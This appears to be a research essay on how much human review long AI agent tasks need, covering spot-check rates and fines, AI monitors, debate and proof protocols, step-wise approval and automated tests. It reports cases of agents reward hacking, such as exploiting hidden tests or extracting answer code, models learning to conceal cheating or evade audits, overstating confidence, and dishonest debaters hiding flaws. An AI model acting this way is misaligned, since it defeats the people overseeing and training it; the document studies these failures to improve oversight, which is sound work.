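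If a developer can guess which circumstances make misbehavior more likely, it can check more of the runs where they occur. Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks are impossible, and the agent cheats on 10% of those and never on other tasks. It then cheats on 0.1% of all tasks, so people would have to check about 3,000 random runs to have a 95% chance of finding an example. They would need to check only about 30 if they sampled only from the impossible tasks.

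AI systems can be unsafe overall even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do great damage there if people did not understand the steps. Reviewers would have plenty of steps to sample, but they would approve the harmful ones because they would not understand what those steps led to.

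### Whether larger penalties can replace checks

Economists have a cheaper remedy for rare inspections, which is to punish more severely. If cheating gains an agent g and a check catches it with probability p, cheating stops paying once the penalty F satisfies

p × F > g, or F > g / p

To deter cheating, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain if inspectors check 10% of cases, and more than a hundred times if they check 1%. If cheats who are caught also lose the gain, nine and 99 times are enough. In Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, all combinations of the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty deter equally well if the expected penalty is the same. Since a reward is only a number, a developer could in principle check almost no runs and set enormous penalties.

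The first difficulty arises when the inspector also responds to incentives. In the standard inspection game, cheats and inspectors adjust to each other until neither gains by changing. Cheats are indifferent when the probability of inspection, p, equals the gain from cheating, g, divided by the penalty, F, so a larger penalty leads to fewer inspections. Inspectors are indifferent when the share of cheats times the benefit of catching one equals the cost of a check, so the amount of cheating does not depend on the penalty. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in a game between an AI model that solves tasks and another that audits it. If longer tasks double the cost of a human check and the benefit of catching a cheat stays the same, the equilibrium share of cheats doubles. A developer can avoid the paradox by committing to a spot-checking rate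 and keeping to it even when the results look good.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested Becker's prediction in training in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained a small language model to score highly on a flawed reward model, and audited a random share of its answers. A pair of stronger reward models scored the audited answers instead, and an answer's score was reduced by a fine if the flawed model had overrated it by more than a set tolerance. They audited 2%, 5% or 20% of answers, with fines of 50, 20 and 5 respectively, so the audit rate times the fine was always 1.

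Of the three combinations, those with more frequent audits improved the answers more. AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 66.6% of the time with no audits, 67.2% at a 2% audit rate and 71.4% at a 20% rate. Each tenfold increase in the audit rate raised that figure by 3.9 percentage points, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.5. Rare, severe audits reduced exploitation but barely improved the answers. With them, the share of the reward gain that the stronger models did not confirm fell from 41% to 20%.

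Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise, and the variance of the fines does rise as audits become rarer. A fine of F with probability p has an average of p × F and a variance of F² × p × (1 − p). When p × F is fixed at 1, the variance is (1 − p) / p, which is 4 at a 20% audit rate, 49 at 2% and 999 at 0.1%. A 2% audit rate covers about ten of the 512 answers in each training step, and the few that incur a fine dominate the update. The result comes from models with one to two billion parameters and audits by other models, and a different algorithm might handle large fines better. The variance would still rise, because it follows from the sampling.

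Penalties in training also differ from penalties in law because a training algorithm learns only from the penalties it applies, whereas drivers slow down for speed cameras that have never caught them. If an agent commits a fault in one of 1,000 runs and people check 10 of those runs, there is a 99% chance that they miss the faulty one, and then the size of the penalty makes no difference to the update. A reward model trained on the checked runs also cannot learn to penalise a fault that never appeared among them.

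A larger penalty may also teach an agent to hide. In Hochberg's mathematical model of training, an agent can work honestly, cheat openly, or cheat in a way that a monitor detects less often. Applied to spot checks, the condition for concealed cheating to pay better than open cheating is

p × (1 + F) × (d₁ − d₂) > c

Here d₁ and d₂ are the chances that a check exposes open and concealed cheating, c is the cost of concealment, and F and c are in units of the reward. Checking fewer runs makes the left side smaller, which reduces the incentive to conceal. Multiplying the total penalty (the lost reward plus any fine) by 1 / p restores it. Suppose a check exposes 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating. If 10% of runs are checked and the only penalty is losing the reward, concealment is worthwhile only when c is less than 6% of the reward. Adding a fine of nine times the reward raises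 that threshold to 60%.

Honest work could still earn more reward than concealed cheating if the fine is large enough, but Hochberg shows that this requires checks to flag concealed cheating more often than they wrongly flag honest work. The necessary fine also depends on how often checks catch concealed cheating, and a developer cannot learn that rate from the cases it catches. Because of the risk of concealment, OpenAI leaves rewards unchanged on training samples that its misalignment monitors flag. Hochberg finds two changes that avoid the problem under some conditions: fixing whatever flaw rewards cheating, and rewarding agents for truthfully reporting that a task is impossible. The 1 / p rule is correct for an agent that weighs expected penalties, but it works poorly as a way to reduce human checks in training.

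### Choosing which runs to check

A developer can get more from the same number of checks by directing them at the runs or decisions most likely to need checking. This requires a way to identify those runs or decisions before a person has looked at them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark for measuring how well AI monitors do this in software engineering. The monitor points out decisions that a user should verify, along with the evidence for them, and the user judges whether the decisions are acceptable.

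AgentMonBench has three parts with 100 cases each. In the first, the researchers deleted requirements from a task's documentation, and the monitor has to find the decisions in the code that the documentation no longer specifies. In the second, they changed five behaviours in a code base in ways that its existing tests did not detect. One change replaces an exact-match score with a looser measure of similarity. The third uses real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitor is given the session up to the objection and has to identify the decision that provoked it.

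On the real sessions, eight models given the raw record cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases. First grouping the record into linked behaviours raised the range to 37% to 61%. For three of the models, the average hit rate on the raw record fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. A reviewer reading a random 10% of the record would see any given piece of evidence only 10% of the time, so monitors are well worth using to direct reviewers' attention. But they would still miss the relevant evidence in more than half of the longest sessions, and agent runs at a 40-hour horizon can be much longer than these sessions.

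Another possible guide is the agent's own confidence. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and a percentage for its confidence. Answers below a chosen confidence level went to a human reviewer, whom the researchers assumed to be right 90% of the time. The combined reliability is

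(share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × 0.9)

The researchers chose each system's confidence cutoff on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, requiring 95% statistical confidence that reliability was at least 76%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without help, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet the target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%.

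Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better predicted which of its answers were wrong. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, Sonnet 5 gave the correct one higher confidence about 68% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. At the chosen levels, about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were right, compared with about 78% of GPT-5.4's.

Both systems finished well above the target, at 85.6% for Sonnet 5 and 82.8% for GPT-5.4. By the same formula, people reviewing answers at random would have had to check about 75% of Sonnet 5's answers and 58% of GPT-5.4's to reach those levels. Selection therefore reduced the number of checks by a factor of 2.5 for Sonnet 5 and 1.5 for GPT-5.4. If the same reductions applied in the worked example, they would delay the crossover by about five months and two months respectively.

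Some of the gap between the systems comes from where their confidence levels happen to fall. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different percentages, and no level short of reviewing everything met the target. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen ranked its answers better. But Qwen needed 62% of its answers reviewed, compared with 34% for MiniMax, because its nearest usable level overshot the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets. They also never had people carry out the reviews, so the 90% figure for reviewers is an assumption, and it limits reliability to 90% however many answers are reviewed.

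Another weakness of choosing runs by a rule is that the agent can learn the rule during training. The experiments on fines tested both random audits and audits targeted at answers that the flawed reward model scored much higher than a second reward model did. Per audit, the targeted audits improved the trained model about as much as random ones. The two reward models disagreed more as training went on, which raised the share of audited answers from the planned 5% to 8.2%. Slightly more answers than expected, 3.7%, also had scores just below the level that triggered an audit. The difference from random audits was not statistically clear, but it would be expected if the model were learning to avoid audits. An agent rewarded for unreviewed work would have a similar reason to overstate its confidence.

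It is therefore safer to pick some runs at random, even when a monitor picks most of the runs that people check. The random checks show how often the monitor misses a fault. They also allow an unbiased estimate of average behaviour, provided each verdict is weighted by the inverse of its run's chance of being checked. If people check half of the flagged runs and 1% of the others, each verdict on a flagged run counts twice and each verdict on an unflagged run counts 100 times. A single fault found among the unflagged runs then changes the estimate a lot, and this is the same noise that made rare, heavy fines work badly.

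## Splitting long tasks into parts that people can check

Reading a sample of runs leaves most of the work unread. A developer could cover all of it by cutting each run into parts that reviewers judge separately. Researchers call this decomposition. By itself, it saves expert hours only if checking time grows faster than task length.

### What splitting saves and costs

Suppose checking a whole task takes C hours. One of k equal parts is 1/k as long, so with checking exponent b it takes C / k^b hours to check. Checking all the parts takes

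k × (C / k^b) = k^(1 − b) × C

At b = 1, the total is still C, so splitting saves nothing. At b = 1.5, checking ten parts takes about a third as long as checking the whole. At b = 0.5, it takes about three times as long, because reviewers lose whatever made long tasks relatively quick to check, such as learning the background only once. If b is between 0.5 and 1, as seems most likely, splitting increases the total expert hours needed.

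Reviewers would probably work on parts of a fixed length, such as a day's work, so longer tasks would have more parts. Total checking time would then grow in proportion to task length, whatever the value of b. Splitting therefore helps if b is above 1, but it never makes checking time grow more slowly than task length.

Someone also has to check that the parts fit together. Suppose a 40-hour task needs 5.7 hours of checking and the exponent b is 1.5. Checking it in ten parts takes 1.8 hours, which saves 3.9 hours. But ten parts make 45 pairs, and if any pair could conflict, the saving is gone once reviewers spend more than about five minutes on each pair. If each part connects only to the next, there are nine joins, and the saving lasts until reviewers spend about 26 minutes on each. b may be above 1 because reviewers have to check how parts fit together, in which case much of the apparent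 saving comes from leaving out that check.

Splitting a review is better at saving calendar time than reviewers' total hours. A first review of a GDPval task takes 109 minutes, of which about 49 are probably spent learning the task. If ten people shared the review, each would need those 49 minutes plus six for a tenth of the remaining work. They would finish in half the time but use more than nine hours between them, five times as much as one reviewer. A developer might accept the extra hours if a verdict would otherwise arrive after the model had changed.

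### OpenAI's book summaries

OpenAI tried decomposition on a task that takes people many hours to judge. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels, averaging over 100,000 words. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, so a fixed rule cut each book into short passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the book.

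Labellers worked on one node of this tree at a time. They wrote example summaries or compared two summaries from the model, judging each only against the text the model had received. A reward model was trained on these comparisons. Reinforcement learning then treated each summary as a separate task, with no reward passed from one to another.

Splitting the task saved labellers a lot of time. A labeller took over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks. In the time needed for 100,000 small demonstrations and comparisons, labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

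Labellers saved this time because they judged only a sample of the points in each tree and, at the higher levels, trusted the model's summaries of the text below. Splitting alone would not have saved time, because the passages add up to the whole book and a labeller who judged every passage summary would have to read all of it. Reading time is proportional to length (b = 1), and in that case the formula gives no saving.

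Wu and colleagues tested the models on 40 popular books from 2020, each of which two labellers had read in full. On average, the best model's summaries were significantly worse than people's, and many read like lists of events. Just over 5% scored 6 out of 7, a score that OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes as similar to the average human-written summary. Another 15% or so scored 5.

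Whole-book summaries also scored well below the summaries at any single step, because mistakes at each level carried into the next. More human feedback at the higher levels did not fix this. A model trained only on the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on the full tree. Wu and colleagues could not fully explain the result, but found that labellers agreed less when they were judging from less coherent summaries.

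OpenAI presented the project as a first step towards having models help people evaluate other models. Several of the same researchers later studied models that write critiques for human evaluators. Models can now process a whole novel at once, so they no longer need it split into parts, but people's reading speed hasn't increased since 2021.

### Checking an agent partway through

An agent's run can also be split by time, with a person confirming the work at several points. In *When Should Users Check?*, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played the cooking game Overcooked. Each person supervised every kind of task once with a single confirmation at the end and once with extra confirmations along the way. An algorithm placed the extra confirmations by weighing the time each would take against the expected time to find a mistake and redo every step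 after it.

The extra confirmations cut the average total time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. Tasks with errors in the middle took about 2% less time, and those with late errors took 4.5% more.

A developer that only wants to know whether a run succeeded would save less time from splitting tasks. The agents' work took 78% of the total time, and much of the saving came from having fewer steps to redo. Participants spent more time on confirmations overall, even though each one took 38% less time. For example, two confirmations at 62% of the original time would take 24% longer than one original confirmation. All the compared runs also contained an error, but about half of all runs at the 50% time horizon succeed, and extra confirmations only add time to those.

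Finding the mistake took 17% less time, and search time could fall further on long runs. The study's participants mostly searched step by step from the last point they had confirmed. If the interface grouped steps into larger blocks, a person could find the faulty block first and then search inside it. Search time might then grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, since ten halvings can find one step among a thousand. This works only if the person can tell which half contains the mistake without reading both.

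### Debate follows one disputed branch

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, after which a person judges which agent gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a large code change. One agent writes the code, and a second agent, the critic, claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first agent defends the function by tracing through it. The critic disputes one step, a call to a library, and the first agent cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can now settle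 the dispute by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the change.

The number of exchanges can stay small even for very long work. Suppose the author states what the situation was halfway through, the critic picks the half that contains the mistake, and they repeat this until one step is left. If each step is a minute of human work, a 40-hour task has 2,400 steps and needs 12 halvings, a work month needs 14, and a work year needs 17.

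The original theory of debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption for the honest debater. In its simplest protocol, one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's effort grows as T × log T, slightly faster than the computation itself, while the number of human judgements stays constant.

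This theorem assumes that a person would always give the same answer to the same question and that the debaters can predict those answers. It also requires cross-examination, which means questioning separate copies of a debater that cannot coordinate their answers. Most importantly, the work must come with a complete written argument that a person could in principle check by reading all of it. Debate then saves the person from reading the whole argument, but it does not let people judge work that they could not have judged with enough time.

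A more realistic version allows human answers to vary. Suppose a debater reviewing studies of caffeine and learning excludes one for a methodological flaw, and predicts that three quarters of people would agree. If the other debater objects, the judge asks human raters and compares their answers with the prediction. The number of judgements now grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to changes in the human answers. If every answer's probability shifts by at most δ, the conclusion's probability must shift by less than K × δ. If every step of a computation matters, K can be as large as the number of steps, in which case the method doesn't reduce the number of human judgements needed.

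The number of judgements can be constant and still be large. With K equal to 1, the published protocol has the judge sample the disputed answer about 20 million times. Proofs of this kind seldom aim for small constants, and a version that the researchers checked by computer uses different ones, so a practical protocol might need far fewer samples. But the theorem guarantees only that the number doesn't grow with the length of the work.

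*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a debate the judge has to inspect. It models the question as a function of n input bits, and the judge reads single bits of the input or of what the debaters wrote. Its main theorem is that debate can efficiently decide exactly those problems for which the judge needs to read a number of bits that grows as log n. If the answer depends on every input bit, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, and choosing bits at random can lower that minimum by at most three.

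The method is again to have one debater write out a computation and the other point to a mistake. For a computation made of s simple logic operations, the judge reads

log₂(s) + 3

bits. The logarithm is the length of the address that the critic gives, and the other three bits are the disputed operation's output and its two inputs. The researchers give about 20 bits as the requirement for an input of a million bits. That is the minimum, and the actual number depends on the size of the computation. A million operations need 23 bits and a trillion need 43, which is still a tiny amount of reading.

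The assumptions are stronger than in the 2023 paper. Both debaters have unlimited computing power, everyone knows the exact rule for judging the debate, and no step depends on a human opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list all three among their open problems, along with whether debates between real language models would show the same growth. Most experiments on debate have used language models as judges, so they cannot show how many human hours a debate would take.

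### What logarithmic growth would do to the crossover date

If the theory did carry over to human reviewers, it would change the projection more than any plausible budget. Suppose a reviewer has to inspect log₂(H / s) places in a task of length H, where s is the length of a single step, and spends a hours on each. Checking time reaches the allowance of K hours per run after

t* = D × (K / a − log₂(H0 / s))

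months, where H0 is today's horizon and D its doubling time. K now stands outside the logarithm, so each additional a hours per run pays for another full doubling of task length.

With one-minute steps and half an hour per place, a 40-hour task takes 5.6 hours to check, almost the same as in the worked example. A 10-hour allowance covers 20 places, enough for a task of about 17,500 hours, or nearly nine work years. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches that length in July 2029. If it doubles about every seven months, the rate Kwa and colleagues measured, reaching it would take about five years instead of two and a half.

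The table compares this with other kinds of growth. Every row starts from 5.6 or 5.7 hours of checking for a 40-hour task and uses the 3.6-month doubling time.

| Growth of checking time | Crossover at 10 hours per run | Crossover at 20 hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to task length | February 2027 | June 2027 |
| Square root of task length | May 2027 | December 2027 |
| Logarithmic, half an hour per place | July 2029 | July 2035 |
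| Logarithmic, but time per place grows with the square root of task length | April 2027 | October 2027 |
| Constant | None | None |

Doubling the allowance delays the crossover by six years under logarithmic growth and by less than four months under proportional growth. But the theorems limit only the number of places a judge inspects. If a reviewer needs more background to understand a disputed step in a longer task, the time per place grows along with the number of places. The advantage then disappears quickly, as the fourth row shows, and the crossover comes even earlier than under plain square-root growth. The half-hour is also an assumption, since nobody has timed people judging disputes from week-long agent runs.

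### Proofs from a single AI

Debate depends on a capable opponent with an incentive to win. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that the two AIs may not be equally capable and may both lack a reason to be truthful. They instead use interactive proofs, in which a single untrusted AI answers a checker's questions until the checker either accepts its claim or catches a mistake.

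Such proofs cannot work for every task that relies on human judgement. If the result depends on every one of a million human answers being right, a checker has to examine them all unless an opponent points out the wrong one. Chen and colleagues therefore assume the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong.

In their most efficient protocol for robust computations, the AI first commits to a complete list of questions and answers, using a cryptographic code that prevents it from changing them later. It then proves that those answers lead to the claimed result. The checker opens random entries in the list and asks people whether the answers are right. The number of human judgements is proportional to 1 / ε and does not depend on the length of the work.

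This is spot-checking with a guarantee that the unchecked answers at least lead to the stated conclusion. If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, 300 random checks will find at least one wrong answer about 95% of the time. If fewer than 1% are wrong, robustness means the result is still right. A survey of many studies might be this robust, but a program that one wrong line can break would not be.

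The protocol also requires a precise description of how the result follows from the answers, which most office work lacks, and it assumes that the AI cannot break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues have another protocol that needs only one query and no robustness, but it works only if the source of answers behaves like a low-degree polynomial. They show how to put a database into that form, but there is no reason to expect human judgement to fit it.

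### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate can fail even when both debaters know that an argument is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

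Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number known to be a product of smaller primes that nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and splits this into the claims that it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can prove that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to say which. Splitting the range again doesn't help. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, because finding factors is so obviously harder than testing whether they exist, but they could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they studied.

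A judge who checks a few random steps usually can't tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one, because almost all the steps in the obfuscated argument are correct too. Judges also have to be very reliable. The honest arguments in the experiments had about 30 steps with less than half of the structure filled in, and often required the judge to be at least 99% confident about a step. With 60 steps and an independent 1% chance of error on each, the judge would get at least one step wrong 45% of the time.

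Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to make it wrong. The 2023 protocol avoids obfuscation by requiring the full argument in writing, which takes the AI far more work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impossible, because a computation that is short in an AI's own terms can be too long to write out in steps that a person could judge.

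Prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper with the code-review example, is designed to avoid both problems. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The two AIs repeat the process on that claim, and a person judges the last claim.

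Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimate is off by only one percentage point. The prover's reward is proportional to these errors, so it gains very little by hiding a flaw from both itself and the estimator.

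The guarantee for honest provers mainly requires that the prover know the right answer to every smaller claim it might raise and that its argument be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this is stable with ρ = 4. An argument that fails if any one of its claims is false has a ρ as large as the number of claims.

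If the conditions don't hold, a correct argument may lose, but a dishonest prover still cannot win on average against a good estimator. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a dishonest one, though a developer would lose some correct work that depends on every detail. An earlier version of the paper had an error in this theorem, and the corrected version from July 2026 uses a different definition of stability.

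The method could be hard to use in practice. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each split. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. Splitting in two keeps it small but requires many rounds, and the reward guaranteed to an honest prover shrinks with each round. With ρ = 2 and 12 rounds, enough for a 40-hour task in one-minute steps, the guaranteed reward can be as low as 1/8,192. Real training would have to detect that advantage among much larger random differences in reward.

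### Tasks that resist splitting

METR leaves out tasks that people can trivially split, so its time horizon covers tasks chosen partly because they are hard to divide. This seems to rule out splitting the tasks in the projection.

People may be able to check work in parts even when they cannot split the work itself. In METR's debugging example, the faults appear one at a time, but the record of the finished run contains every repair in order, and a reviewer can judge any repair with a short account of what came before it. How much time this saves depends on how long that account has to be. If it grows with the task, the time per place grows too, as in the fourth row of the table.

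Some faults are visible only when the parts of a task are considered together. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. Wu and colleagues' model summarised this as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it was an invitation to dance. The model made this mistake despite having earlier summaries to refer to. Wu and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which small details throughout a book imply growing love or resentment. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme never reaches the summary of the whole book. An agent could similarly do harm through many steps that each look routine.

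Debate partly solves this problem, because the critic can read the whole run and object to how the parts combine. Barnes and Christiano added to every round the question of which answer is better, given everything both sides have said. This lets a debater challenge a set of true statements that together mislead. But if the evidence consists of 30 small details, the judge has to look at most of them, so the number of places to inspect depends on the fault rather than on the logarithm of task length.

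### Rewarding each step

A developer can also split the training, so that people never have to judge a whole run. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with rewards that arrive later, which lets an agent learn a long plan from its final score but also lets it learn reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. Over many steps, the agent could prepare an exploit through actions that each look harmless.

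*MONA* (2025) removes the credit for later rewards. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and each action earns only

immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. An agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful. It has no reason to learn a plan that would help later but that the overseer can't understand, because the plan would get no extra approval now. The agent can still fool the overseer about a single step, but that kind of reward hacking is easier to deal with.

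With this method, agents don't learn plans whose value the overseer cannot see in advance. If a better way to run a month-long project began with steps that looked pointless to the overseer, training would discourage those steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning could find such a plan by trial and error. This drawback may grow with task length, because an early step's value is harder to predict when its results are further away.

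The effect on the crossover depends on how the developer collects approvals. If a person spends one minute on each of 500 actions, approving a run takes more than eight hours, and that time grows in proportion to the number of actions. But each approval is a complete training signal for its step, so a developer can collect approvals for a sample of steps and train a reward model to predict the rest, much as OpenAI did with its book summaries. The effort needed for each judgement then no longer has to grow with the length of the task, unless the overseer has to understand more of a longer task to tell whether a step is good.

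## Handing the checking to tests and to other AI models

Spot checks, splitting and step-by-step approval all rely on people to judge the work. A developer can instead use an automatic test, another AI model, or how the work turns out in the world. Then nobody has to check each run, and the crossover formula no longer limits how long the runs can be. But someone still has to make sure that the substitute rewards the right thing, and that may also take more work as tasks get longer.

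### Proofs that nobody has to read

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Reading it once, at ten seconds a line, would take a person about 47,000 hours, or 24 work years.

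A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct without anyone having to read it. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same output. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved, assuming set theory, never to accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all 175,187 files that found no errors.

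The only part of this that required mathematical judgement was deciding whether the Lean statement of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it. The statement belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

Understanding the proof is taking much longer than checking it. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of AI models, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Training doesn't need this understanding, because the algorithm uses only the result of the check. Once people have settled the statement to be proved, the human time needed to check a proof does not depend on its length, so the checking exponent b is 0.

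Checking that the statement is right can take a lot of work, however. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The code looks right, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, so setting a, b and c to zero makes the statement false. An expert would spot this quickly. The classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem that the company Axiom's AI system has proved in Lean, is much harder to check. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which would take 93 hours to check at a minute per line. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the theorem.

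Sometimes the code proves a different theorem from the one in the paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the main theorem. The code for one paper, on a conjecture open since 1960, proves only one of its corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main theorem in these cases, but a training setup that rewarded any proof that compiled would have rewarded these proofs too.

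### Large programs with cheap tests

Software comes close to this when tests can capture most of what a program should do. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (spring 2026), Greenblatt described giving agents two such projects, which he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One program beat or nearly beat a large commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs and missing features. The other was mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind, and the code quality was low.

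Greenblatt spent one to two hours writing instructions, some of which he reused for other tasks. If the agents did 500 to 2,000 hours of work, writing the instructions took 0.05% to 0.4% as long. GDPval's experts took about 14% of a task's length to review the work. The comparison favors the agents, because Greenblatt also had to remind them of priorities and nudge them to continue, and because writing instructions is a different job from judging the product.

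Agents do well on these tasks because they can write a set of tests and keep changing the program until it passes more of them. A mistake rarely ruins the project, since a later test is likely to expose it. Greenblatt estimated that the 50% time horizon on easily verified software tasks that need few new ideas was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, though he had expected it to be 4 times longer. As of March 2026, he put the 50% horizon on these easily verified tasks between a month and several years, but thought that the horizon for 90% reliability was much shorter.

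Tests that are easy to run help the developer train the agent and help the agent while it works. Greenblatt suspects that the second benefit is larger. He thinks agents do much worse when only the developer can check the work than when the agent can check it too. The further drop in performance when the work is hard for anyone to check is smaller. Tests do not supply ideas, though. On an AI research task with results that were easy to check, the agents made only a few days' to just over a week's progress, mainly because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them.

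One objection to the 20-fold figure is that such projects are easy to divide among many workers who each know little about the whole. If the horizon were the time each worker on a large team would need, it might be a few days. Greenblatt replied that this was reasonably likely. The figure would then be weak evidence about long tasks that are hard to divide, the kind METR tries to measure.

For the crossover, the main effect of tests is to move human effort from the run to the task. Each of Starace and colleagues' grading lists took roughly as long to write as a single attempt took to grade. Suppose that writing an automatic grader takes as long as checking one run, and that the grader then scores 320 runs, the number that Mechanize assumes for each task. Expert hours now go 320 times as far, which delays the crossover by

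3.6 × log₂(320) = 30 months

when b is 1. If graders for longer tasks take proportionally longer to write, the crossover still comes, only later.

### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent can pass a test by reward hacking. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's May 2026 Frontier Risk Report found that reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes these as runs in which the agent hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated.

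Cheating this common is easy to discover, because a random sample of 18 successes would have a better than 95% chance of including an illegitimate one. Removing it from the training signal is much harder, because a reviewer would have to check every success. If a developer trained on scores with the same error rate, nearly one success in six would reinforce cheating.

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June, cheated more often than any other public model that METR (2026) had evaluated with the same agent software. On one task, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

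Cheating also pays better on harder tasks. Suppose an agent completes a share s of its tasks properly and finds an exploit that makes the test accept a share d of its failures. The exploit raises its score by

(1 − s) × d

If an exploit passes the checks on 60% of the tasks an agent would otherwise fail, an agent that already completes 90% of its tasks gains six percentage points. One that completes 10% gains 54, far more than it could quickly gain by improving its work. Developers want tasks that agents often fail, so they end up choosing the tasks on which exploits raise scores most. Consistent with this, METR's progress report found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to.

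Automatic detection has helped people find runs in which models cheated, but it has not replaced human review. For METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers flagged runs with unusually high scores and had another model read the agents' outputs for signs of cheating. Both methods raised so many false alarms that METR used them only to pick a small set of runs for manual review. The researchers then examined every run in three groups of tasks where models had cheated in high-scoring runs. They found far more cases, because many attempts at cheating had failed to produce a high score, and a filter for high scores would miss them.

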